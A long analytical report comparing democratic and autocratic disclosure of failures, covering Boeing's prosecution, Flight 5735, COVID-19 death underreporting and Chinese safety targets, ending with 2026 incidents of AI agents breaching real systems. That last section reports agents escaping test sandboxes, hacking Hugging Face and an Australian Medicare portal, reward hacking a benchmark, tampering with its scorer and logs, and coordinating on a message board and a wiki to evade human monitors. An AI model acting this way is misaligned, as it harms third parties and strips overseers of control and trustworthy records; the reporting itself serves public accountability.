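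The U.S. Department of Justice told the court in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme for detecting fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. On 29 May 2025 the Department signed a new agreement that dropped the charge in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant and requires no independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He said he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

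Relatives of the dead challenged both agreements. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit appeals court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the first agreement stopped binding anyone once Boeing broke it, so there was nothing left to set aside. The same court had rejected the families' challenge as premature in 2023, as their lawyer complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The 2026 opinion also held that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review the dismissal of the charge itself. Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the court had refused to rehear the case by 26 May. Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over the crashes, though prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the new agreement.

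The American system was better at investigating the crashes than at judging Boeing. Within two years of the second crash, anyone could read the internal e-mails, the FAA's estimate and the names of the managers involved. The victims' families got this information but not a trial of the company.

### How flying in China became safe

Chinese airlines once had a poor safety record. Between 1992 and 1994, three crashes in China killed more than 100 people each, and two more Chinese airliners crashed with similar losses in the spring of 2002. From August 2010 to March 2022, Chinese airlines made roughly 40 million flights without a fatal crash. The world's airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16, according to IATA's *国际航协发布 2025 年全球商业航空安全报告* (2026), a press release from the industry's global association. At that rate, Chinese airlines would have had about 11. American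 airlines did as well or better, with no major crash from February 2009 to January 2025.

Foreigners contributed a great deal to the improvement. The CAAC modelled its rules closely on the FAA's. Boeing trained Chinese pilots, mechanics and managers, and from 2004 a joint programme of American agencies and companies paid for more courses. Chinese airlines sent many trainee pilots to flying schools in the United States and Australia.

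Central authority also helped. The CAAC could refuse to license new airlines when the industry was growing faster than the supply of trained crews. From the late 1990s it also required airlines to monitor recorded flight data, which U.S. airlines did voluntarily. The data let managers check for mistakes without relying on anyone to report his own. The disease reporting network of 2004 had the same purpose, but it still depended on a doctor being willing to enter the case.

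Aviation also suits a one-party state better than most hazardous technologies. Nobody can hide a wrecked airliner for long, and foreign manufacturers and regulators have a right to take part in the investigation. China's leaders and their families fly on the same airlines as everyone else. The CAAC could also be open about failure. After a crash in the north-eastern city of Yichun killed 44 people in 2010, the government published a full report within two years that criticised the captain, the airline and the officials supervising it.

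China still borrows from abroad in its civil aviation safety rules, the Ministry of Transport's *民用航空安全管理规定* (2025), which took effect in July 2026 and cite the international standard on safety management as one of their bases. The rules also place safety work under the leadership of the Communist Party and its "overall national security" concept. The CAAC has cited national security in refusing to explain China's worst air accident in decades.

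### Flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800, an older model without MCAS, dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside on its way from Kunming to Guangzhou, killing all 132 people on board. For the first few days the CAAC spoke readily to reporters. Reuters' *China examines cockpit voice recorder from crashed airliner* quotes an official as saying that the first recorder seemed to have survived fairly well and that there had been three pilots in the cockpit, one more than usual. The CAAC sent the voice recorder to the laboratories of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, according to AIN's *Cockpit Voice Recorder from China Eastern 737 Sent to U.S.* (2022). The data recorder followed. Meanwhile, officials censored reports and discussion of the crash in China.

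The CAAC's preliminary findings identified no problems with the crew's licences, rest or health checks, the condition of the aircraft before take-off, the weather or the radio traffic. In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the American assessment, that someone in the cockpit had flown the aircraft into the ground. The CAAC denied that the crash was intentional.

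International rules call for a final report within a year if possible and otherwise a statement on each anniversary. The CAAC issued its last statement in March 2024, according to The Star's *Plane crash still unsolved after four years* (2026). In 2025 it rejected a request for information, saying that "disclosure may endanger national security and social stability", as quoted by the blog Live and Let's Fly. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* gives a similar account. Chinese citizens have a legal right to ask for government information, but the exemption for social stability is broad enough to cover almost any embarrassing accident.

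### How the recorder data came out

The NTSB held a copy of the flight data but could not release it for two years. International rules forbid a country assisting an investigation from publishing anything about it without the consent of the country in charge. American law also bars the NTSB from disclosing such records until that country issues its final report or two years have passed, and then requires their release. In March 2024 Sathya Silva (2024), the NTSB's lead investigator on the case, explained this to her Chinese counterpart in an e-mail later published under the heading *Fwd: China Eastern*. She warned him that requests for the data might start arriving the next day, and said she would prefer the CAAC to publish it in a final report.

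Two years later, on 1 May 2026, the NTSB released a study of the recorders dated 1 July 2022 in response to a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear who had made the request. According to the specialist blog Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735* (2026), six CAAC staff had worked on the study, so the CAAC had known its contents for three years and ten months.

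The study reports that both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" at cruising altitude. On a 737, a pilot must pull each switch up before moving it. The engines lost speed, and the aircraft pitched down and made a full roll. The control wheel moved back and forth, which Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator, takes as a sign that two people were fighting over it. John Cox, a safety consultant, agrees that the commands came from the cockpit but calls the evidence of a struggle "not overwhelming". Chen and Broderick's *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* reports that the analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash. Regan's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* quotes Tony Stanton, an Australian consultant, who stressed that the data alone cannot establish who moved the switches, or why.

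India faced almost the same evidence in June 2025, when an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad and killed 260 people. Its investigators' preliminary report disclosed that both fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" and that one pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel. Pilots' unions objected that such a brief extract unfairly implied guilt. Democracies can be late too, since India had still not published a final report by May 2026, as The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel* (2026) notes. But India, a poorer country than China, had disclosed the central fact within 30 days.

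The CAAC may have quietly ordered Chinese airlines to watch their pilots' mental health more closely. That would be a correction within China, but other countries could not learn from it. Pilots everywhere are reluctant to seek psychiatric help because they may lose their medical certificates, a problem experts raised again in the Associated Press's *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle and fuel cut* (2026). A published account of how a crew of three lost control of the cockpit would have been useful to every airline.

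The voice recorder had a battery, so it kept running after the data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet. American technicians recovered four recordings from it and sent them to the CAAC. The NTSB says it kept no copies, so another request in Washington can't produce them.

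## What studies across many countries find

A dozen well-known failures cannot show how much regime type matters on average. COVID-19 allows a better comparison because the same danger reached nearly every country within a few months, and almost every government published a death toll that outsiders could check. Most of the studies compare democracies with autocracies, a broad group that includes monarchies and military governments as well as one-party states.

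### Deaths that governments did not report

Official tolls are hard to compare because countries defined a COVID-19 death differently. Some counted only people who had tested positive, which left out many victims where tests were scarce. Russia counted only those for whom an autopsy confirmed the disease as the main cause of death. Researchers therefore turned to excess mortality, the number of deaths above a baseline usually drawn from the previous four or five years. They divide this by the official COVID-19 toll, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the government counted most of the deaths.

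*Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) gives COVID-19 death figures for Peru and Belarus. Peru at first required a positive test and reported 69,342 deaths. When it widened its definition to include people with symptoms or a known contact, the toll rose to 180,764, about 2.6 times the original count and close to estimates of excess mortality. In Belarus, an autocracy, excess deaths between March 2020 and March 2021 were about 14 times the official toll.

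The ratio does not show why deaths are missing. Peru, a democracy, had too few tests and corrected its own figure. Belarus stopped publishing general death statistics in June 2020, and outsiders could calculate the ratio only because hackers had obtained passport records. *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) notes that Belarus never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021, and concludes that its government clearly fabricated the data.

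Excess mortality is also an imperfect measure. It includes people who died because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go to one. It also hides some COVID-19 deaths, because distancing almost eliminated influenza for two winters. New Zealand and Norway had fewer deaths than expected, so the ratio of excess to reported deaths is meaningless for them. The ratio also becomes enormous when the official toll is close to zero. It exceeded 1,000 in Tanzania, whose president declared the country free of COVID-19 in May 2020. Studies of many countries therefore usually compare the gap, or excess deaths minus reported deaths per 100,000 people.

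### Did autocracies cope better?

Several early studies found that more democratic countries fared worse at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) summarises some of them. Juan Dempere compared 156 countries and found that the most democratic had imposed the mildest restrictions in the first wave and reported the most cases and deaths per million people. Yao, Li and Wan studied 148 countries and also found that more democratic countries had more deaths early in the pandemic.

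Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021), in *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, set out three possible explanations for the lower death rates that autocracies reported. The "efficient autocracy" hypothesis is that autocracies actually contain disease better because they can impose and enforce lockdowns. This is the argument for central command applied to epidemics. The "biasing autocracy" hypothesis is that autocracies falsify their figures. The "simply different autocracy" hypothesis is that politics has little to do with it, because autocracies tend to have younger populations, who die less often, and to test less, so they miss more deaths.

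To distinguish between these explanations, Cassan and Van Steenvoort followed reported deaths in 137 countries for the first year of each country's epidemic. By the end of the year, democracies had reported about 42 more deaths per 100,000 people than autocracies, or 3.7 times as many. The gap grew mainly in the first two months and again from about the eighth month. Adjusting for each country's income, hospital beds, air pollution, share of people over 65 and similar characteristics removed the early increase but not the later one. Also adjusting for the strictness of each government's restrictions changed almost nothing, which counts against the efficient autocracy hypothesis.

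They attributed the remaining difference to false reporting, which they estimated had hidden about 400,000 deaths, around 13 per cent of the world total at the time. The estimate assumes that they included every other relevant difference between the two groups of countries, but they left out some, such as the number of tests. They present the result as suggestive, not as proof of manipulation.

Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, measured openness directly, with an index that Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland built from gaps in countries' economic statistics. The study covered deaths reported by 108 countries up to 12 December 2020. Once the analysis controlled for openness and other factors, regime type no longer predicted reported deaths, but openness did. A country a quarter of the way down the index reported about 36 per cent more deaths than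 one three quarters of the way down. Openness is unlikely to cause deaths, so the less open countries were probably underreporting them. But the index stops at 2010, and Annaka found that accounting for the share of people over 65 could also remove the difference between regimes.

### Studies of the gap

Cassan, Van Steenvoort and Annaka all had to infer hidden deaths from reported ones. Neumayer and Plümper instead compared reported COVID-19 deaths with monthly WHO estimates of excess mortality from March 2020 to December 2021. Their most reliable results come from 93 countries that published their total deaths. They adjusted for infections, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of restrictions and the effectiveness of government. Democracies reported more COVID-19 deaths, but autocracies had a larger gap between excess and reported deaths. On average, the most autocratic countries left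 out 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people per month than the most democratic, which would be about 6,350 deaths a month in a country of 50 million.

The study explains the gap more by opportunity than by motive. Every government wants to look successful, including one that faces an election. But in a democracy, independent health agencies collect the figures, and journalists may notice if the government alters them. A government that controls both the agencies and the press can lower the reported toll without inventing figures, by defining a COVID-19 death narrowly. One weakness of the study is that it controls for infections using official counts. If autocracies also hid infections, some of the gap the model attributes to regime type may have come from a worse epidemic.

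Knutsen and Kolvani asked whether the competence of the state also matters. They used excess mortality estimates from *The Economist* for up to 175 countries. Their ratings of democracy and of how impartially officials apply the law came from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on each country. The averages in the table are theirs, except for the last row, which is the sum of the two rows above it.

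| Deaths per 100,000 people, to September 2021 | 91 more democratic countries | 81 more autocratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 116 | 39 |
| Missing from the official toll | 51 | 152 |
| Total | 167 | 191 |

The democracies look three times worse on reported deaths but slightly better on total deaths. The small difference in total deaths disappears after adjusting for income, age and state capacity, so democracy on its own had no clear relationship with how many people died, but state capacity did. Moving from the least to the most impartial administration was associated with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000 people.

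The two factors also interacted. Democracy was associated with fewer deaths only in countries whose administration was at least about as impartial as Mexico's or Poland's. Where administration was weakest, democracies may even have lost more people than autocracies. Democracies had a clear advantage in honest reporting from a somewhat lower level of capacity. In the most autocratic countries, a more capable state made no detectable difference to deaths or to the accuracy of the toll. Knutsen and Kolvani explain this in terms of will and ability, much like the distinction that Hollyer and colleagues drew for economic statistics.

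Some of these estimates may be partly circular. Many countries lack usable death registers, so *The Economist* predicted their excess deaths from 121 indicators, including a few of V-Dem's ratings of political freedom. The WHO also predicts missing figures, but it uses official COVID-19 deaths as an input, so it probably understates the gap between official and excess deaths in countries that hid deaths. Neumayer and Plümper's sample of 93 countries avoids both problems and still shows a larger gap in autocracies, which makes the finding on false reporting the most secure of the pandemic results.

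The evidence that democracies saved more lives is weaker. Martín-Martín and colleagues found that, across 80 countries in 2020, each additional point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, a large difference compared with the average of 923. But only ten of the countries were authoritarian, and the index includes a score for how well the government functions, so it mixes democracy with state capacity. Neumayer and Plümper also found fewer excess deaths in democracies, but the result was barely distinguishable from chance in their sample of 93 countries and indistinguishable from it in a larger sample of 158.

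The studies that found an autocratic advantage used reported deaths, mostly from the first months of the pandemic. The virus spread early through rich, urban countries with many foreign visitors, a large share of which are democracies with old populations. The advantage shrinks when studies use later data, measure excess mortality or adjust for age, and it disappears when they do all three. A few autocracies did keep deaths very low, as Neumayer and Plümper acknowledge, but so did New Zealand and Australia.

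### Industrial accidents under sanctions

Epidemics test reporting better than they test safety regulation. *Do sanctions spell disaster* (McLean and Whang, 2019) is closer to the question of technology because it examines industrial safety when a country's companies come under economic pressure. Sanctions act much like a recession and affect accidents in two opposite ways. Factories that produce less have fewer opportunities for accidents, but companies that earn less cut their costs, including safety spending. A government can prevent such cuts by enforcing its rules. McLean and Whang expected democratic governments to do so more often, because citizens can vote them out after a disaster.

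*Do sanctions spell disaster* reports that accident damage increased under sanctions in nondemocratic countries but not in democracies. This supports Sen's argument about elections in a field where he did not test it, and it concerns prevention, which is harder to observe than disclosure. But the harshest sanctions tend to fall on autocracies, often during a war or political crisis that would strain safety anyway. Concealed accidents would bias the comparison the other way, by making autocracies look safer. The study also concerns pressure from foreign governments, whereas Boeing's managers were under pressure from a competitor and from their own promise to an airline, and the FAA did not stop them.

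### Preparing for natural disasters

Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, studied how many people need urgent help when an earthquake, flood or storm strikes. They argue that democracy, through elections and a free press, makes the government aware of the public's demand for protection, while good institutions, with competent and honest officials, ensure that shelters are built and building codes are enforced.

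Turkey and China, both prone to earthquakes, illustrate the press's role. Turkish newspapers attacked the government's incompetent response to a series of disasters in the 1990s, and its response to an earthquake at Bingöl in 2003 was more efficient. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, in which thousands of Chinese children died in badly built schools, Chinese reporting focused on the rescuers' heroism and hid the failure to enforce building codes. Turkey's improvement came only after people had died, as did the correction of the 737 MAX.

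Ahlbom and Povitkina statistically compared 125 countries, rating both democracy and institutional quality from 0 to 10. In the simplest comparison, each extra point of democracy went with about 36 per cent fewer people affected per disaster, and each extra point of institutional quality with about 40 per cent fewer. When they allowed for income, population and the frequency of disasters, the figure for democracy fell to about 13 per cent and the one for institutional quality fell to almost nothing.

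They then let the effect of democracy vary with institutional quality, *Q*. In this model, one extra point of democracy changes the natural logarithm of the number of people affected by

0.471 − 0.106 × *Q*.

At a quality score of 2, the effect of democracy is +0.259, or about 30 per cent more people affected. At a score of 8, it is −0.377, or about 31 per cent fewer. The effect changes from harmful to helpful at a score of about 4.4, which is between those of Bangladesh (about 3) and Poland (about 6). Knutsen and Kolvani later found the same pattern for COVID-19, which makes it more credible, although both studies relied on V-Dem's ratings of democracy.

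The pattern appears only in comparisons between countries. Countries that became more democratic during the period did not have significantly fewer people affected. Ahlbom and Povitkina suggest that this is because institutions change slowly, and shelters and warning systems last for years after a change of government. That is plausible, so the data cannot show whether becoming a democracy makes a country safer.

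### China's death ceilings

Comparisons between countries treat each government as a single actor, but in China the party leadership itself has often been deceived, as it was about SARS in Beijing. Two studies by the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang measure how such deception works in industrial safety.

In 2004 the central government introduced a programme to cut accidental deaths by 2.5 per cent a year, according to econlife's *a safety incentive that creates unintended consequences* (2015), a post on an economics blog. Each province received "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, and exceeding one would harm its officials' chances of promotion. Some provinces also adopted a rule known as "No Safety, No Promotion" for local officials.

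Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, examined the deaths that provinces reported under the programme. Provinces cannot control accidents precisely enough to finish the year just under a ceiling, so if they all report honestly, about as many should finish slightly above it as slightly below it. Instead, the reported figures showed a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accident. A province near its limit might have closed some dangerous mines in December, but that would probably not produce such a break in every category, so manipulation is the more likely explanation.

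A province's deaths in one year influenced its ceiling for the next, so officials with few deaths had a reason to exaggerate them to keep the ceiling high. Fisman and Wang found no evidence that they did. They also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives. The targets may therefore have saved lives as well as encouraged false reports, but it is hard to know how many lives because the evidence for the decline comes from the same reports.

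Local inspectors could also be too lenient. Fisman and Wang, in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers elsewhere. The pattern also held for changes within the same company, so it does not simply reflect connected companies doing more dangerous work. Connected companies received fewer reports of major safety violations as long as nobody died. This is regulatory capture in a one-party state, similar to what the House committee found at Boeing. The difference in death rates was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting targets. These targets apparently made the regulators stricter, although they also gave them a reason to overlook deaths.

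### What the numbers cannot settle

Catastrophic failures of technology are too rare for statistical comparison across countries. The three best-known reactor meltdowns at civilian power stations happened in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, and one more accident in either kind of state would change the tally considerably. Researchers have instead studied earthquakes, epidemics and routine industrial accidents because they are common enough to count. But a government does not cause an earthquake, and it usually has less to hide after one than after an explosion at its own plant. The pandemic results may therefore understate how much an autocracy would conceal about a failure it was directly responsible for.

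Wealth is harder to account for, because adjusting for it may remove part of democracy's effect. In the disaster study, that effect shrank a great deal after adjusting for income and other differences. But Cassan and Van Steenvoort cite research suggesting that democracy promotes economic growth, in which case part of the benefit of wealth is also a benefit of democracy. Data from one period can't completely separate the two.

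The samples also leave out informative countries. Ahlbom and Povitkina excluded Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain because they had no V-Dem ratings for them. All four are rich autocracies that might have weakened their result. Neumayer and Plümper's 93 countries include few of the poorest, which often cannot register every death.

China is only one case in each of these samples, and the average for autocracies describes it poorly. Its government probably undercounted the first deaths in Wuhan, by a factor of up to three according to estimates that Knutsen and Kolvani cite from *The Economist*. It then kept infections very low until at least the end of 2021, which few other autocracies managed.

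## AI agents from American companies that exceeded their limits in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into another American company's systems. Over the next four months, the public learned of similar behaviour by other OpenAI agents and by agents from its rivals Anthropic and Google. The known damage was small, so these incidents count as early signs of misalignment. They are harder to study than the disasters of earlier decades because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

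### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switches off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and it confines the agents to closed environments. In July it ran one of these tests, ExploitGym, on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it did not intend to release. Some of the agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

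Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data were affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, where agents had also taken control of machines. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found that the agents held credentials Hugging Face had already identified as stolen, and OpenAI told Hugging Face. OpenAI published its first statement the following day (OpenAI, 2026).

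Much like the Forsmark plant in Sweden after Chernobyl, Hugging Face had evidence on its own premises and could publish it without anyone's permission.

Counted from 20 July, OpenAI's disclosure lag was one day. But its own report describes a series of precursors:

- 8 May. An agent in training, given a task it could not complete offline, tries to reach the internet and fails.
- 12–13 May. Agents that should be working separately begin leaving notes for one another in a shared system. The notes grow into a message board.
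- About 26 May. Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices this and the message board.
- 27 June. A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advise that it need not stop.
- 5 July. After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of the shared system. They take it offline and add new restrictions.
- 7 July. The cyber tests resume. The next day agents get round the new restrictions.

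People inside OpenAI had seen agents exceed their limits more than six weeks before the break-in, but the public learned of those warnings only on 26 August, about three months after the first sighting. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise on 5 July that the message board existed or what it meant. Similarly, after Davis-Besse, engineers understood the danger but nobody followed it through to a decision. At OpenAI, those who saw the warnings worked for the same company as those who could have stopped the tests, so the warnings had fewer organisations to pass through.

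Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter than OpenAI, which wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Still, OpenAI published this account itself, 37 days after it traced the attack, whereas the supplier's internal warnings in the Three Mile Island case came out through newspapers and investigators.

### What the agents were after

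OpenAI says the agents were cheating. In ExploitGym, a model has to develop a working attack on a piece of software, and the agents looked for the solutions online. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In late July, Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation, based on Hugging Face's technical account. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

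OpenAI also invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research works on keeping AI systems under control. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board and about 700 had joined in the attack, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

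The team interpreted the agents' motive differently from OpenAI. According to Greenblatt (2026), its Redwood member, the agents found a way within four hours to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days working out how to make the scorer, the program that marks their answers, accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. On this reading, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

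An agent that steals an answer spoils one test result, but agents that tamper with the scorer and the logs make it harder for people to find out what the agents have done. The investigators found spoofed material in 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, so the record of the agents' actions needed checking too. Their explanation of the agents' motive is an inference by three people with six days of access, but they had no obvious reason to make the agents look worse.

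Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told the Science Media Centre that describing the incident as "going rogue" wrongly suggests the system had developed a mind or motive of its own. His caution is sensible, but a system can be misaligned without having a mind, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their tasks.

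OpenAI presents the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled the agents. In its later experiments, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks agents' actions in the public products, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. This is reassuring about the public products but less so about OpenAI's laboratory, where some of its most capable models ran without the protections its customers had.

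### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period left out the warnings of May and June and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that these terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed to the deeper problem that groups like METR depend on the companies' goodwill for access and so must weigh how hard to press them.

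INSAG had a similar problem in Vienna in 1986, when it had to accept the Soviet account of Chernobyl because no other evidence existed. METR and Redwood were better placed because they could read what the agents had written, and they published a finding that differed from OpenAI's. But OpenAI chose which weeks they examined. The Kemeny Commission took sworn testimony at Three Mile Island and did not need the utility's consent to its terms. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations after serious incidents. The Decoder reports that these would cover which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

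One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Nobody can know whether it was the last, but people inside the companies already knew of other incidents.

### The German wiki

In early September Reuters reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki on programming. Nolan describes a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. For about two months agents used the wiki to swap advice on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors, making more than 15,000 edits. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to carry on. The activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, which the researchers took as a sign that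 the company had found out and stepped in.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial did not cover executives. The company did not say when it had learned of the incident, and argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such events.

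The argument has some force, since no company had an obvious place to send such a report. But OpenAI had published a long technical report on a similar case days earlier, on 26 August. If the employees were right, the company already knew about the wiki by then. After the Hugging Face incident, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI asking whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

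On Sen's account, this mechanism favours democracies. Outsiders could study a public website, insiders could talk to a reporter, and the news report forced an admission. Nobody appears to have punished the employees as the Wuhan police punished Li Wenliang, though they may have stayed anonymous because they feared dismissal.

OpenAI then set up a voluntary framework for reporting such cases. Its first reports, on 16 September, covered six incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026; Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). On 16 October, OpenAI added four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

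### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. They held aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened any patient's records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "there were blocks which were clearly coming back" and that the agent had found a way around them.

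Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach at the time. OpenAI found it in a review of past tests that the company began after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Step | Date (Australian time) | Days since the previous step |
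|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the case | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Albanese's office and the national cybersecurity officials know | 19 September | 9 |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

The public announcement therefore came 97 days after the break-in and 43 days after OpenAI detected it. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those 43 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That is a long time, given that the victim could have helped check the facts. OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for about 36 hours. Earlier in September the deputy prime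 minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person. The government received no formal notice until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The Australian government was responsible for the other 14 days of delay. Its security staff spent several of them confirming and repairing the weakness, which is a good reason not to publicize it. But in the messages, staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. An elected government in a country with a free press had a motive to control the timing of bad news, as officials in Guangdong had in 2003. The Australian government, however, delayed for only two weeks, and parliament published the messages within ten weeks.

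OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, which Altman had declined to attend. Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He promised immediate notice to those affected and a review of tests going back to November 2025, and he supported mandatory reporting. More than 100 organisations had received notices about OpenAI's agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

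On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by his own department and security agencies. One asked the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans to create a regulator that can fine companies and test their models, and will introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

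Australia's response has weak points. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, although Albanese had said in September that an investigation would examine why official systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. Marles had called the impact relatively minor, which is a fair description of the effect on data but understates the importance of the precedent. SBS News' *Literally terrifying* quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh as saying that Australians were "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

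### Anthropic, Google and the outside testers

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents without waiting for a victim or a newspaper to name it. On 30 July it said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, the earliest in April, during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It announced a fourth case in September. The July statement was not entirely unprompted, since it came nine days after OpenAI's first statement, when reporters and customers were already asking every developer the same question.

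In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's article on the Medicare breach, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Google confirmed the incident only after a press report.

Mistakes in the test set-up caused trouble for outside testers too. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI post of early August about two incidents, one during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other at a contractor called Irregular. Irregular's invented target had the same name as a real website, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the model attacked the real site. This was closer to an ordinary accident than to misalignment, because the model was following its testers' instructions and its only error was attacking the wrong target.

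| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July, about three to four months after the earliest case | Anthropic |
| Google's test | May | By late September, within five months | The press |
| German wiki | Spring, until June or later | Early September, at least two months after moderators began deleting pages | Reuters |
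| Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September, after 97 days | The Australian prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, after three days | The victim |

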